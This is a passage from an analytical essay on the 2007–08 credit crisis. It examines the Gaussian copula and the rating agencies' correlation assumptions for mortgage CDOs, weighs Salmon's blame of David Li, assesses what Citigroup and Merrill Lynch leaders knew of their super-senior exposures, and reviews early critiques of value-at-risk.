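|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2.5% | None | Practically zero |
| 0.3 | 33% | 16% | None | 0.13% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 30% | 7% | 1.7% |
| 0.8 | 84% | 42% | 22% | 3.3% |

The average default rate is 5 percent in every row. A higher ρ makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely, which helps the owners of the junior tranche and hurts those of the senior tranche. Based on the historical default rates Fitch used, the senior tranche of the same pool of loans would be rated AAA at a ρ of 0.3, A at 0.6 and BBB at 0.8.

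Even an accurate AAA rating would not have distinguished this tranche's risk from that of a AAA corporate bond. A corporate bond can default because of the company's own bad luck, but this tranche fails only when the whole economy is in terrible shape and most other investments are losing money too. Coval and colleagues argue that investors should have demanded much more interest for that risk than on a corporate bond with the same rating.

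### What David Li added

Vasicek's formula needs a large pool of similar loans. JPMorgan's CreditMetrics system (1997) dropped that requirement by using Monte Carlo simulation with correlated random draws. Both were one-period models, which estimated whether a borrower would default within, say, five years, but not when.

David X. Li, a statistician with actuarial training, modeled the timing of corporate defaults in a 2000 paper. He had taught at a Canadian university with an actuary who was studying annuities for married couples. Insurers priced these annuities as if the spouses' deaths were unrelated, although people are more likely to die after losing a husband or wife. Correcting for this "broken heart" effect cut the value of a joint annuity by about 5 percent. Actuaries had made the correction with a copula, a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one.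 Li applied the same idea to companies, replacing death with default.

Salmon (2009), in *The formula that killed Wall Street*, prints Li's equation for two borrowers, A and B. In slightly different notation it is

Pr(T_A < 1, T_B < 1) = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(F_A(1)), Φ⁻¹(F_B(1)), γ)

T_A is the time until A defaults, and F_A(1) is the chance that A defaults within a year. Φ⁻¹ converts that chance into a threshold, such as −1.645 for 5 percent. Φ₂ is the chance that two normal variables with correlation γ both fall below their thresholds. If each borrower has a 5 percent chance of default and γ is 0.3, the chance that both default is about 0.7 percent, compared with 0.25 percent if they were independent. Replacing 1 with another number of years gives the chance that both default within that time.

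Investment banks needed this because they had to revalue and hedge their contracts every day for years, while rating agencies mostly had to grade a CDO once. Standard & Poor's (S&P) used a one-period model, CDO Evaluator, from November 2001 and adopted Li's kind of model only in December 2005. Fitch ran a one-period model year by year, and Moody's seems to have kept to one-period models too. People now call all these models Gaussian copulas because they link borrowers through the same normal distribution.

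### How an agency rated a mortgage CDO

MacKenzie (2011), in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, reconstructed the agencies' methods from technical documents and 87 interviews, 29 of them from before the crisis. At all three agencies, one group rated mortgage securities and another rated CDOs. A CDO made of mortgage securities went through both:

1. The mortgage group rated each mortgage security. S&P based its test for AAA on the Great Depression. In MacKenzie's illustration, if that meant defaults of 10 percent on ordinary mortgages, an AAA tranche backed by risky subprime loans might have to survive defaults of 40 percent. Lower ratings required much less protection. The agencies also penalized pools concentrated in one region, so lenders mixed loans from all over the country.
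2. An arranger bought the BBB tranches of many such securities and put them into a CDO.
3. The CDO group took the BBB ratings as given and converted them into default probabilities, much as it did for corporate bonds. It did not go back to the mortgages.
4. It chose a correlation, ran the copula and rated the CDO's own tranches.

S&P took the correlation it used for mortgage securities from corporate debt. Before it used a copula, S&P had a rule of thumb that lowered the ratings of companies in any industry making up more than 8 percent of a pool. In 2001 its analysts chose 0.3 as the correlation between companies in the same industry, partly because that gave results similar to the old rule. Mortgage securities had defaulted too rarely for a reliable estimate, and S&P used 0.3 for them as well. Moody's typically used a similar figure, 0.22, and added 0.1 for securities issued in the same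 year. Fitch apparently used 0.55, though its year-by-year method may have made this no stricter in practice. Fitch's share of CDO ratings fell from about 65 percent before 2004 to about 15 percent in 2006 and 2007.

Arrangers paid for the ratings, and one of MacKenzie's interviewees said that a correlation of 0.5 would have made CDOs of BBB mortgage tranches unprofitable to create. But MacKenzie found no clear evidence that the agencies chose 0.3 to win fees, and in 2001 the number looked cautious. Subprime securities then made up only 30 to 40 percent of a typical mortgage CDO, and an estimate for 1995 to 2002 put the correlation of losses between pools of American mortgages at 0.06. Critics at the time complained about a different S&P assumption, the zero correlation between companies in different industries.

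This is a good defense of choosing the number originally, but a weaker one of keeping it. By 2004, subprime securities commonly made up three-quarters or more of the pool, so the correlation among them mattered far more, and the agencies had a large business to lose.

### Diversification counted twice

The one-factor model shows why 0.3 was too low. In a large pool of mortgages, the borrowers' individual luck averages out, so the pool's losses depend almost entirely on M. Two large pools of similar loans will therefore lose about the same share in the same economy. If their BBB tranches begin to take losses at the same point, the tranches will fail together, so the correlation between them is close to 1 even if the correlation between individual mortgages is only 0.3.

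Pooling a hundred corporate bonds removes most of the risk specific to each company. A hundred BBB mortgage tranches have very little such risk left to remove, because the underlying mortgage pools have already averaged out the risks specific to individual loans. The mortgage group had already counted that diversification, and the CDO group counted it again.

Some CDO specialists at one agency discovered the problem in about 2006, out of what one of them called "intellectual curiosity". They applied Vasicek's old model to the underlying mortgages, divided the losses at random among the securities, and counted how often the BBB tranches failed together. The correlation was about 0.8. They never wrote up the work because mortgage CDOs were not their responsibility at the time and they knew their method was crude.

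The agencies did perform this kind of analysis, called a drilldown, on CDOs built from tranches of other corporate CDOs. One group handled both layers of those deals, and it merged all the underlying debts before running the model. The resulting ratings were less generous, and the market stayed small. MacKenzie takes the contrast as evidence that the split between departments mattered, not just the pursuit of fees. That seems right, since the agencies could have earned fees by rating either product leniently.

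### Small errors and missing history

Coval and colleagues also tested how small errors in the inputs affect the ratings of their simulated CDOs. They created 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5 percent chance of default over five years and a correlation of 0.2 with the others in its pool. They cut each pool into tranches, then combined the 40 middle tranches into a new CDO and cut that into tranches too.

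| Assumption | Senior tranche of a first-round CDO | Middle tranche of the second-round CDO |
|---|---|---|
| As above | AAA | AAA |
| Default probability 7.5% | AAA | BBB range |
| Default probability 10% | A range | Too low to rate |
| Correlation 0.4 | A range | B range |
| Correlation 0.6 | BBB range | C |

An increase in default probability from 5 to 7.5 percent would barely change the rating of the bonds themselves. At 10 percent, the second-round tranche loses half its expected payoff. A mortgage CDO was a second-round product of this kind. The simulation understates its risk in one respect, because it treats defaults in different pools as unrelated, while real mortgage pools all depended on American house prices.

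The rating agencies had little data on what falling house prices would do. Subprime securities dated only from the 1990s, and house prices had risen almost continuously since then. The delinquency rate on subprime loans doubled within six months in 2000, yet most BBB tranches were unharmed, partly because struggling borrowers could still sell their homes for more than they owed. Analysts could easily take that episode as proof that the securities were robust.

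On a conference call on 22 March 2007, staff at the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked Fitch about its subprime model. According to the firm's account, reproduced by Coval and colleagues, Fitch said the model assumed house prices would keep rising by a low or middling single-digit percentage each year. Fitch said the model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for long, and that if they fell by 2 percent a year, the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches.

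MacKenzie compares the three-year default probabilities in S&P's CDO software in June 2006 with what happened to subprime securities issued from 2005 to 2007.

| Original rating | Assumed default rate over three years | Share in default by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |

AAA mortgage securities defaulted about twelve times as often as S&P had assumed, but nearly all of them had so far avoided default, though many had lost their rating. Defaults were far more common among the lower tranches, which were used to build mortgage CDOs. With S&P's assumed default probability of 0.488 percent and a correlation of 0.3, the one-factor model puts the chance that 56 percent or more of a large pool of BBB tranches would default at about 1 in 2.7 million. With a correlation of 0.8, the chance is about 1 in 660.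 The default probability was badly wrong too, but the higher correlation alone makes this outcome about 4,000 times as likely.

The AAA tranches of the CDOs therefore did much worse than the AAA tranches of the mortgage securities. Merrill Lynch underwrote mortgage CDOs with 30 AAA tranches in 2007, and by the following summer the agencies had cut 27 of them to junk. More than 80 percent of all mortgage CDOs issued in 2007 formally defaulted, which usually meant that the pool was no longer worth enough to cover the tranches originally rated AAA.

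### Building pools to pass the test

The agencies published their models so that arrangers could see how a deal would be rated. Anyone could download CDO Evaluator and run 100,000 scenarios in about two and a half minutes on an ordinary PC, so arrangers could adjust a pool until it passed.

For *‘A device for being able to book P&L’*, MacKenzie and Spears (2013) spoke to two people who had used optimization programs to find the highest-yielding pool that would still support a large AAA tranche, and to a third who worked for a firm that sold such software to investment banks. Suppose the model treats two BBB securities as identical, but one pays 1.5 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate and the other pays 2.5. The program will choose the second. That security probably pays more because other investors think it is riskier, so the program fills the pool with assets whose risk the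 rating understates. Jorion made a similar criticism of LTCM, though LTCM did not intend to mislead itself.

These pools also displaced the people who used to check the loans. Buyers of BBB tranches had often been specialists with their own models of mortgage default. They asked for individual loan records, spent up to a week studying them, and sometimes refused to buy until the lender changed the pool of loans. By 2005 and 2006, CDOs were buying about 90 percent of new BBB subprime tranches. CDO managers often had less than a day to review a tranche, and a manager who disliked everything on offer still had to buy something to complete the deal and earn the fee. One such firm had no correlation model of its own, and a senior figure there gave MacKenzie a blank stare when he asked which one it used.

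Even people who expected a mortgage crisis could misjudge the CDOs. A trading group at Morgan Stanley bet against $2 billion of BBB subprime tranches through credit default swaps. To pay the premiums, it sold protection on roughly $16 billion of AAA tranches of mortgage CDOs, whose pools consisted largely of the same kind of BBB tranche. If the traders were right about the BBB tranches and those tranches were highly correlated, the AAA tranches would fail too. The AAA tranches did fail, and the group lost about $9 billion. MacKenzie argues that anyone trading corporate debt correlation elsewhere in the bank would have recognized the danger immediately.

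### The correlation crisis of May 2005

Traders in corporate debt had already learned that changes in correlation could lose them money. From 2003, banks traded standard tranches on fixed lists of companies, typically 125 per list. They used the copula to calculate the correlation implied by a tranche's market price, and began to treat this "implied correlation" as something they could buy and sell.

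Many hedge funds made the same trade. They sold insurance on the lowest tranche of a list and bought insurance on the next one up, earning more than they paid. They chose the amounts so that a general change in companies' credit would leave them roughly even. In the one-factor model, they had hedged against M but not against Z. Bad luck at one or two companies could hurt the lowest tranche and leave the next one untouched.

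On 5 May 2005 S&P cut the debt of General Motors and Ford to junk. A large hedge fund apparently decided to get out of the trade. Its trades moved both prices against everyone else with the same position, and some of them had to get out too, much as LTCM's imitators had in 1998. On some days, banks could find no correlation that made the copula match market prices. Several hedge funds and some banks lost heavily, but there was no spectacular bankruptcy and the episode got little attention.

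A banker told the *Financial Times* at the time that people had thought the models "almost infallible". One of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees rejected this in January 2007, saying that traders knew such a hedge worked only "if nothing else changes". He had a motive to say so in hindsight, but the existence of a market in correlation supports him, since nobody would trade a number they believed was constant. Banks kept using the copula, partly because their accountants and risk controllers relied on it.

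### Did the formula kill Wall Street?

Salmon's article, first published in *Wired* in February 2009, made Li famous outside finance. Salmon called Li's formula "instrumental in causing the unfathomable losses" of the crisis. In his account, Li made it possible to infer correlation from the prices of credit default swaps, without waiting for actual defaults. Banks and rating agencies then used this single correlation number to turn almost anything into AAA securities. The correlations came out far too low because the swap prices covered less than a decade, when house prices were rising.

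MacKenzie's evidence contradicts much of this. The agencies had only partly adopted Li's version of the model by the time of the crisis, and their older one-period models would have produced much the same ratings. S&P also did not take the 0.3 from swap prices. It chose the number in 2001, four years before the industry standardized credit default swaps on mortgage securities. It picked 0.3 partly to reproduce the results of a rule that involved no copula, so it might have given many of the same ratings if Li had never written his paper.

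The pattern of losses also does not fit Salmon's story. The heaviest users of Li's kind of model were the derivatives departments of investment banks, which dealt mainly in corporate debt. They lost money in the crisis, sometimes about a billion dollars, but it takes roughly $20 billion to $50 billion in losses to destroy a global bank. Losses of that size came from mortgage CDOs, which other departments often handled and which one quant described as "either less quanted or not quanted at all". Quants have an obvious interest in saying so, but the write-downs support them. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) puts total write-downs for major banks and insurers at $520 billion. Mortgage CDOs accounted for about $218 billion of that, some two and a half times as much as mortgage securities held directly.

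Salmon's account of the broader family of models is better supported. The agencies did use a Gaussian copula to rate mortgage CDOs, and the result depended on a low correlation. He also reports that the managers who made the big decisions could understand a single correlation number but not the mathematics behind it. Most buyers of mortgage CDOs, however, did not consider the correlation because they saw only the rating.

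Salmon's article includes a better explanation than its headline, from Kai Gilkes, who had spent ten years at rating agencies. Gilkes told Salmon that Li was not to blame. He said everyone had been counting on house prices to keep rising, and if the agencies had allowed for a fall, "they would have never rated a single mortgage-backed CDO".

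## What did the leaders of Citigroup and Merrill Lynch know?

Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive, later said he did not know about the bank's $43 billion of super-senior CDO tranches until September 2007. Stanley O'Neal, his counterpart at Merrill Lynch, said he was startled to learn that his firm had kept $30.4 billion of such tranches.

If these claims are true, neither man knew the positions existed, so neither could have been fooled by a model of them. But both men faced public blame, and Prince also faced a shareholder lawsuit.

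### How Citigroup came to hold $43 billion

The exposure began with the liquidity put, a promise to buy a CDO's short-term debt if other buyers disappeared. Super-senior tranches were very large and paid little interest, so few investors wanted them. From July 2003 Citigroup got around this in three steps:

1. The CDO paid for its super-senior tranche by selling commercial paper, which is short-term debt that the issuer must keep renewing.
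2. Citigroup promised to buy the paper if investors would no longer accept it below a set interest rate.
3. Citigroup charged a fee for this promise, usually $1 million to $2 million a year.

If investors stopped buying, Citigroup would own the paper, which amounted to owning the tranche. Written answers that Citigroup's lawyers sent to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) list seventeen of these deals, the last from March 2006. The deals totaled about $25 billion.

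In 2006 the bank's treasury department refused to allow any more puts, according to the law professor Arthur Wilmarth in *Citigroup*. The CDO desk then kept the super-senior tranches it could not sell. By the end of September 2007 it held about $18 billion of them, from thirty CDOs. Eleven of those CDOs were issued in 2007, the last on 2 August, eight weeks after a Bear Stearns mortgage fund stopped repaying its investors.

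| Date in 2007 | Retained tranches | Liquidity puts | Total | Who received the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | $14.6bn | $23.2bn | $37.8bn | Senior managers and investor relations staff |
| 10 July | $14.7bn | $24.5bn | $39bn | Senior managers and investor relations staff |
| 15 October | $16bn | $27bn | $43bn | The board and its audit and risk committee |
| 4 November | $18bn | $25bn | $43bn | The public |

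### Why so few people paid attention to it

Thomas Maheras, co-head of the investment bank until October 2007, stressed in *Testimony of Thomas Maheras* (2010) that the CDO business was small, with less than 2 percent of the investment bank's revenue in 2006, its best year. That works out to about half a billion dollars at most. But revenue is a poor guide to the risk of a tranche that pays very little interest. A 12 percent loss on $43 billion would have wiped out a normal quarter's profit for all of Citigroup, which Prince put at $5 billion.

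The tranches also looked almost free of risk. They were usually unrated, because the rating agencies had already rated the tranche below them AAA. American rules required very little capital against liquidity puts, and the bank's own models estimated the capital charge on the retained tranches at near zero. So the positions used hardly any of the capital that managers had to ration.

Murray Barnes, the risk officer who covered the CDO desk, described three stress tests to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The first was a historical simulation that used every 65-day period since the late 1990s. The second, which was meant to be much harsher, assumed that the worst move in every market would happen at once. Both showed no loss on the super-senior tranches, because the worst move on record for those tranches was zero.

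For the third test, risk managers used their judgment to imagine an event with a 3-in-10,000 chance. They assumed that the extra interest investors demanded on these tranches would rise by up to half. If a five-year tranche paid 0.2 percentage points over the benchmark, a rise of half would cut its price by about 0.5 percent, or $215 million on $43 billion. Citigroup wrote off $17.4 billion on its subprime positions in the fourth quarter of 2007 alone.

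Prince read the investment bank's results every day. The report for 2 August 2007 showed a loss of $49 million, $162 million worse than forecast, and Robert Druskin, the chief operating officer, called it "water torture". But the super-senior tranches probably contributed nothing to that loss. Barnes (2010) explained in *Testimony of Murray Barnes* that until the end of June the bank had generally carried them at cost, because newly issued AAA tranches still paid similar interest.

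The scattering of the exposure among several units may explain how the positions grew, but it does not explain why nobody at the top knew the total in 2007. Michael Raynes, who ran the CDO desk, told Prince in September 2007 that until June 2006 the bank had managed the business in "silos", with separate teams for London and New York and for different kinds of CDO. But Barnes testified that his department had set a limit on the face value of super-senior holdings, including those behind the liquidity puts, so somebody at Citigroup was adding up the exposure and comparing it with the limit. Most business lines at UBS had no such limit.

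### When did Prince, Rubin and the risk officers find out?

Prince gave his fullest account in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Interview of Charles O. Prince* (2010). He recalled that Maheras first mentioned the super-senior tranches in mid-September 2007, at a weekly meeting of business heads, and that the liquidity puts came up a week or so later. Until then, he said, the senior managers had worried mainly about loans to private equity firms.

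Prince's e-mails show that he knew somewhat earlier. On Sunday 9 September he wrote to Robert Rubin, a former Treasury secretary who chaired the board's executive committee, that his first meeting with Maheras had gone well. Rubin replied that, according to a colleague, Maheras had given no clear answer on the super-senior tranches, and Rubin asked "isn't that deeply troubling". Prince answered that it had been good for a first meeting.

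A discrepancy of a week or so doesn't mean much in an interview two and a half years later, and Prince's memory was unreliable in other ways. He thought Citigroup had taken back the commercial paper after he left, but the SEC's *Complaint* (2010) against the bank dates the purchases from August, with nearly all of the $25 billion bought by mid-September. He also remembered a board presentation of 31 October as covering losses of a couple of hundred million dollars, though by his own account he had heard the previous weekend that the figure was $8 billion.

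The table's April and July figures cast more serious doubt on Prince's account. According to the SEC, the investment bank gave them to "senior management" while Citigroup was deciding what to tell investors about subprime mortgages. The SEC did not name the managers, so this does not prove that Prince saw the figures, but they had gone well beyond the trading desk five months before he says he heard of the tranches.

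Maheras disagreed with Prince, testifying that the board and the most senior managers had received appropriate information about the investment bank's business. Each man's account protects him, since Maheras's implies that he did his job and Prince's implies that he could not have acted on information he did not receive. Maheras did not say when he had told Prince about the super-senior tranches, and he admitted that he had paid little attention to CDOs himself until early 2007.

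Rubin also said he learned of the $43 billion in September 2007. Wilmarth quotes him as saying that nobody could know what was in a trading book without being "directly involved with the trading arena". This is reasonable for individual trades but not for a position of $43 billion. In 2005, Rubin had helped Prince win the board's approval for a plan to take more risk in bond trading, including CDOs. Citigroup's CDO underwriting rose from $7 billion in 2004 to $36.6 billion in 2006.

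The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission asked Rubin about the figures shown to the audit and risk committee and the board on 15 October. He replied that he was not on the committee and did not recall reviewing its presentation, but he did not say whether he had seen the figures as a board member. Prince believed that the full board had seen the same presentation.

The risk officers had known about the positions longer. David Bushnell, the chief risk officer, told the Commission that his department had approved higher limits as part of a company-wide effort to expand the business. Another risk officer, Ellen Duke, admitted that she had been "seduced by structuring" and had failed to look at the underlying mortgages.

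Accounts differ on how independent these officers were. Wilmarth, citing press reports, writes that the risk managers in bond trading answered to Maheras as well as Bushnell, and that the two men were close friends. Barnes testified that he reported only to Bushnell, and that the business had no say in risk managers' pay.

Accounts also differ on what Bushnell's best-known reassurance covered. According to Wilmarth, Bushnell said that house prices would have to fall 30 percent nationwide before Citigroup had problems with its CDOs. Prince told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that "David and others" had said this about problems for the bank as a whole, "not a problem with CDOs". Even so, it was a poor reason to feel safe about the tranches, because by 2006 some investors had calculated that a fall of just 4 percent would begin to cause losses on the AAA tranches of many mortgage CDOs.

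### Six weeks of questions

After Prince learned about the tranches, he asked questions. He held meetings in the library beside his office and later arranged almost daily calls. He also insisted on meeting Raynes, over his managers' objections, to hear the case from the person running the desk. Barker, the head of bond trading, later said Raynes had expected to be fired on the spot.

Maheras and Barker insisted throughout that the bank was "never going to lose a penny" on the tranches. Prince recalled that Bushnell and Gary Crittenden, the chief financial officer, were more cautious and wanted more testing. Prince also grew uneasy as the housing market worsened. He decided to replace Barker because he thought someone else should manage the losses, and Maheras left within days.

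But Prince had no estimate of the tranches' value that he could trust. By the end of August, according to the SEC, the valuation methods Citigroup was considering gave losses from about $15 million to over $2 billion. By mid-September, senior managers expected to record $300 million to $500 million. On 11 October, Moody's downgraded large numbers of mortgage securities, and other agencies did the same. Later that month, Crittenden called Prince on his way home to say the loss would be about $8 billion.

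On 26 September, George David, a Citigroup director who ran the industrial company United Technologies, e-mailed to ask whether the bank's risk models were "too specific to individual businesses" to catch a rare event that hit several at once. Prince passed the question to Bushnell. He later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that it was a perfectly appropriate question, but that the losses had come from one very small part of the bank.

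American bank and securities regulators met Citigroup's managers on 19 November 2007 and found that the size and nature of the CDO exposure had surprised many of the bank's senior managers and directors. This finding supports Prince's general account, since the regulators wrote it within weeks of the events. But their sources were mostly people who had just lost a great deal of money, and the finding doesn't show that any particular executive was surprised.

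### The $13 billion that investors heard about

Between July and October 2007, Citigroup told investors four times that its investment bank had subprime exposure of $13 billion or slightly less. The figure left out the super-senior tranches and the liquidity puts. On 15 October, Citigroup gave its directors a larger total that included $13 billion of subprime exposure, $16 billion of super-senior debt and $27 billion of puts. These add up to $56 billion, which the Commission rounded to $55 billion. Citigroup gave investors the smaller figure again on the same day.

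The bank also said it had cut its exposure from $24 billion at the end of 2006. The SEC alleged that part of this reduction came from repackaging. Suppose a bank holds $1 billion of subprime securities. It puts them into a CDO, sells the lower tranches for $300 million and keeps the $700 million super-senior tranche. If it doesn't count that tranche, its reported exposure falls from $1 billion to zero, although it still owns $700 million of claims on the same mortgages.

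Prince wrote to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that people inside and outside the bank thought of super-senior tranches as fundamentally different from the subprime assets that were already losing money. Documents from before the crisis partly support this. In April and July, the investment bank told senior managers that it had left the tranches out of its own analysis because the risk of default was "extremely small". In June it gave the SEC's examiners the same explanation, so it was not hiding the positions from its regulators. This explanation is a much weaker excuse for leaving the tranches out in October, when senior managers already expected losses on them.

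The SEC charged Citigroup with misleading investors, and the bank agreed in July 2010 to pay $75 million. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to NYU Law. Crittenden and the head of investor relations paid a combined $180,000, and the SEC brought no charges against Prince or Rubin. The SEC alleged only that Citigroup "knew or should have known" that the figure was too low, so the case did not establish whether the bank knew.

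In November 2010, according to Justia, a judge allowed shareholders' claims over the CDO exposure to proceed against Citigroup and seven executives, including Prince, Rubin, Maheras and Bushnell. Mondaq (2010) reports that the judge relied partly on evidence that some of the seven had attended meetings about the exposure in the summer of 2007. If Prince was one of them, his account cannot be right. But the judge was deciding only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim, and Citigroup settled for $590 million before trial.

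According to The D&O Diary's *Citigroup Subprime Securities Suit Narrowed, Principal CDO Claims Survive* (2010), the shareholders also alleged that even the November figure was too low, because it left out another $10.5 billion of tranches that Citigroup had hedged.

### Merrill Lynch and first place

Merrill Lynch was the leading underwriter of CDOs from 2004 to 2006, and its managers were determined to keep that position. In 2004 it underwrote $15 billion, more than twice as much as Citigroup. When super-senior tranches became hard to sell, Merrill kept producing CDOs and held the unsold tranches itself.

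This was possible because the rankings counted the CDOs that a firm underwrote, whether or not it had sold every tranche. The super-senior tranche was typically 60 to 80 percent of a CDO. Citigroup's desk usually earned about $10 million in fees on a $1 billion CDO. If Merrill earned about the same and kept a $700 million tranche, a loss of less than 1.5 percent on that tranche would wipe out the fee. But the fee counted as income immediately, while the loss might never occur.

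O'Neal told the Commission that he was surprised. He plausibly watched mainly the rankings and the profits, which could both look excellent while the unsold tranches piled up. He might reasonably have assumed that Merrill was making CDOs because customers wanted them, and would make fewer when customers stopped buying.

Sales figures could have misled him too. Wilmarth cites ProPublica's reporting that Merrill, Citigroup and UBS were the banks most active in using new CDOs to buy the lower tranches of their earlier ones. Some of the apparent customer demand therefore came from CDOs that the banks had created themselves.

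O'Neal's claim is harder to check than Prince's because it depends more on his own word, though the Commission accepted it. Even if O'Neal did not know, he ran a firm that had made first place a goal, and someone pursuing that goal should have wanted to know who was buying the product. He could have found out from a monthly report of how much of each new CDO Merrill had sold, without any model of default correlation.

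### Not told, not worried or not asking

Ignorance best explains the conduct of most of Citigroup's directors. Prince thought the board first discussed the super-senior tranches in about the second week of October, and by then the bank had bought back the commercial paper. Ignorance could also explain O'Neal's conduct, if he was telling the truth. It could explain Prince's conduct only until early September, and only if the April and July figures never reached him.

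Maheras, the risk officers and the managers who received those figures did know about the tranches but saw no danger in them. This was deference in the strict sense, because they relied on the credit ratings and had no independent check of the mortgages. Prince told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in March 2010 that it was "inconceivable" that people as experienced as Maheras's team had relied mainly on outsiders' judgment. Three months later, he wrote that he did not believe Citigroup had used any tools or models of its own to evaluate the mortgage securities inside CDOs. The written answer is more believable because it is more embarrassing.

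In the summer of 2007, Prince himself failed to ask which CDO tranches Citigroup held. On 30 July a member of his public relations staff e-mailed him a presentation that put industry-wide losses on mortgage CDOs at $50 billion to $100 billion. On 15 August he wrote to the directors that the credit markets were probably worse than anything they had read but that Citigroup's subprime exposure was limited, and he did not mention CDOs. When the Commission asked whether he had tried to find out which tranches the bank held, he said that in hindsight it was "an excellent question".

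His most famous remark from that summer, that "as long as the music is playing" banks had to keep dancing, is weak evidence of what he thought about mortgages. He said he was talking about loans to private equity firms. This fits his account of a dinner that summer, where he asked regulators to consider ordering banks to tighten the terms of those loans because no bank could realistically stop on its own. So he could worry about a risk he knew about. He also said he had stopped Citigroup's consumer business from making the riskiest kinds of mortgages and had turned down purchases of low-quality loans. It apparently didn't occur to him that the investment bank might own similar mortgages in the form of AAA securities.

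Prince argued that knowing about the tranches earlier would have made no difference. He said Maheras would have told him they were safe, and that he would have "sounded like a lunatic" if he had ordered their sale in the spring of 2007 because house prices might collapse. This argument is convenient for Prince because it makes his failure to ask seem harmless. He is probably right about what Maheras would have said, since Maheras was still calling the tranches safe in October.

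But a chief executive who knew the total could have decided that $43 billion was too much without predicting a housing crash. Citigroup's treasury department had stopped the liquidity puts in 2006, when they stood at about $25 billion. If the chief executive had capped the total in the same way, Citigroup would at least not have added eleven more super-senior tranches in 2007.

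## Who warned against the models, and how did executives respond?

Prince thought that selling Citigroup's super-senior tranches in the spring of 2007 would have looked mad. By then critics had been attacking value-at-risk (VaR) in print for a decade, and people inside Merrill Lynch, Citigroup and AIG had objected to parts of their firms' mortgage business. The public critics mostly warned about models and pay, while the insiders mostly warned about the quality of the loans or how much the firm owned.

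### Taleb against Jorion

Nassim Taleb, then an options trader, began the dispute in a 1996 interview with *Derivatives Strategy*, "The World According to Nassim Taleb". He argued that engineers can rely on models because physical relationships can be modeled very well, while models in the social sciences rest on strong assumptions. He objected to financial engineers treating the two kinds of model as alike.

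Philippe Jorion, who had written a book on VaR, defended it. He accepted many of the technical criticisms but wanted to keep VaR and supplement it with other methods, while Taleb wanted banks to suspend it. VaR's defenders also said it would have exposed the risks behind disasters such as the one in Orange County, California, which went bankrupt in 1994 after its treasurer borrowed heavily to bet on interest rates.

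Taleb (1997), in *Against Value-at-Risk*, replied that nobody needed VaR to see that danger, because at leverage of ten to one, a 10 percent fall can bankrupt an investor, whatever its probability. He also thought volatility was too unstable to forecast, and said he had often seen portfolios of 75 securities move by seven standard deviations or more in quiet markets. He would rather hear a risk manager say that the firm would lose $150,000 if two securities reached certain prices, with no probability attached. He predicted that VaR would become "the alibi bankers will give shareholders (and the bailing-out taxpayer)".

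The point about leverage holds up very well. Any bank that read LTCM's accounts for 1997 could see how leveraged it was. Taleb's remedy is less convincing, because a list of bad scenarios is limited by the imagination of whoever writes it. Citigroup's risk officers used their own judgment to invent a disaster for the super-senior tranches, and it was far too mild. Jorion's position was also easier to act on. An executive could add a stress test to the daily report, but the large banks kept VaR because regulators had already built it into their capital rules and the banks couldn't simply drop it.

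### Shared models and falling markets

In 2001 the Basel Committee was consulting on Basel II, capital rules that would rely more on banks' own risk models and outside credit ratings. *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001) warned that the rules could make crises worse. Value-at-risk (VaR) models assume that forecasts don't affect market risk, just as weather forecasts don't affect the weather, but banks trade on their forecasts and those trades move the market.

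Suppose ten banks each own $1 billion of the same shares and each has a VaR limit of $30 million. With a daily standard deviation of 1 percent, each bank's 99% VaR is about $23 million. If the standard deviation doubles, VaR rises to about $47 million, and each bank must sell about $360 million of shares to get back under its limit. Together they sell $3.6 billion into a falling market, which makes it even more volatile.

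Investors with more appetite for risk normally buy when prices fall. In the simulations that Daníelsson and colleagues describe, VaR rules kept these investors from buying, so prices fell further and the disturbance lasted longer. They cite a real case of crowded selling from October 1998, when the dollar fell from 131 to 112 yen in two days as firms that had made the same bet all tried to get out.

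In 2002, Jorion answered the general charge that VaR causes panic selling. He argued that the Basel capital requirement rose too slowly to do so, because it was based on at least a year of data and a 60-day average of VaR, and that banks held far more capital than it required. This is a good defense of the capital rule, but a weaker one of the trading limits that banks set themselves, because those can force sales the same day.

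The crisis of 2007 was a poor test of this argument. The biggest mortgage losses came from tranches that added almost nothing to VaR, so no VaR limit forced anyone to sell them. The 2001 paper came closer to the problem in a side remark that rating agencies were unregulated and that the quality of their estimates was "largely unobservable". The Basel Committee went ahead with its rules. Wood reports in *Basel II backlash* that most criticism was about technical details until the crisis, when officials began asking for a review of the rules, which were not yet fully in force.

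### Rajan and Li in 2005

Raghuram Rajan, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, was more concerned with pay than with formulas. In August 2005, he spoke to central bankers and academics at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He pointed out that a fund manager's pay rises steeply after a good year and falls much less after a bad one, and that investors compare each manager with rivals (Rajan 2005, in *The Greenspan Era*).

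Managers therefore have a reason to take tail risks that investors can't see. Rajan's example was selling guarantees against default. Till Guldimann, who led the team behind VaR, cited the same practice as a risk that VaR misses. Managers also have a reason to copy one another, because someone who fails along with everybody else can blame the market and find another job. Rajan thought all this might have created "a greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown".

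He got one important detail wrong. He said that banks sold most of the risk of their mortgages and typically kept the slice that takes the first losses, but the tranches that did the most damage at Citigroup and UBS were the last to take losses.

Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, responded at the conference by defending what he called the Greenspan doctrine, a faith in private interest and technological change within a stable economy (Kohn, 2005, *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*). The economist Lawrence Summers called Rajan's premise "slightly Luddite", according to Walker, in *Raghuram Rajan*. Rajan told Walker that people had convinced themselves that the smartest firms must have worked out how to manage the risks. He also recalled two people from the private sector saying "you've got to stop us from taking these risks". Prince made a similar request to regulators in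 2007 about loans to private equity firms.

In May 2005, David Li's copula model failed to match market prices. That September, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that very few people understood the essence of the model, and that the most dangerous part was when people believed everything that came out of it. Standard & Poor's adopted a model of the same kind three months later.

### Objections inside Merrill Lynch and Citigroup

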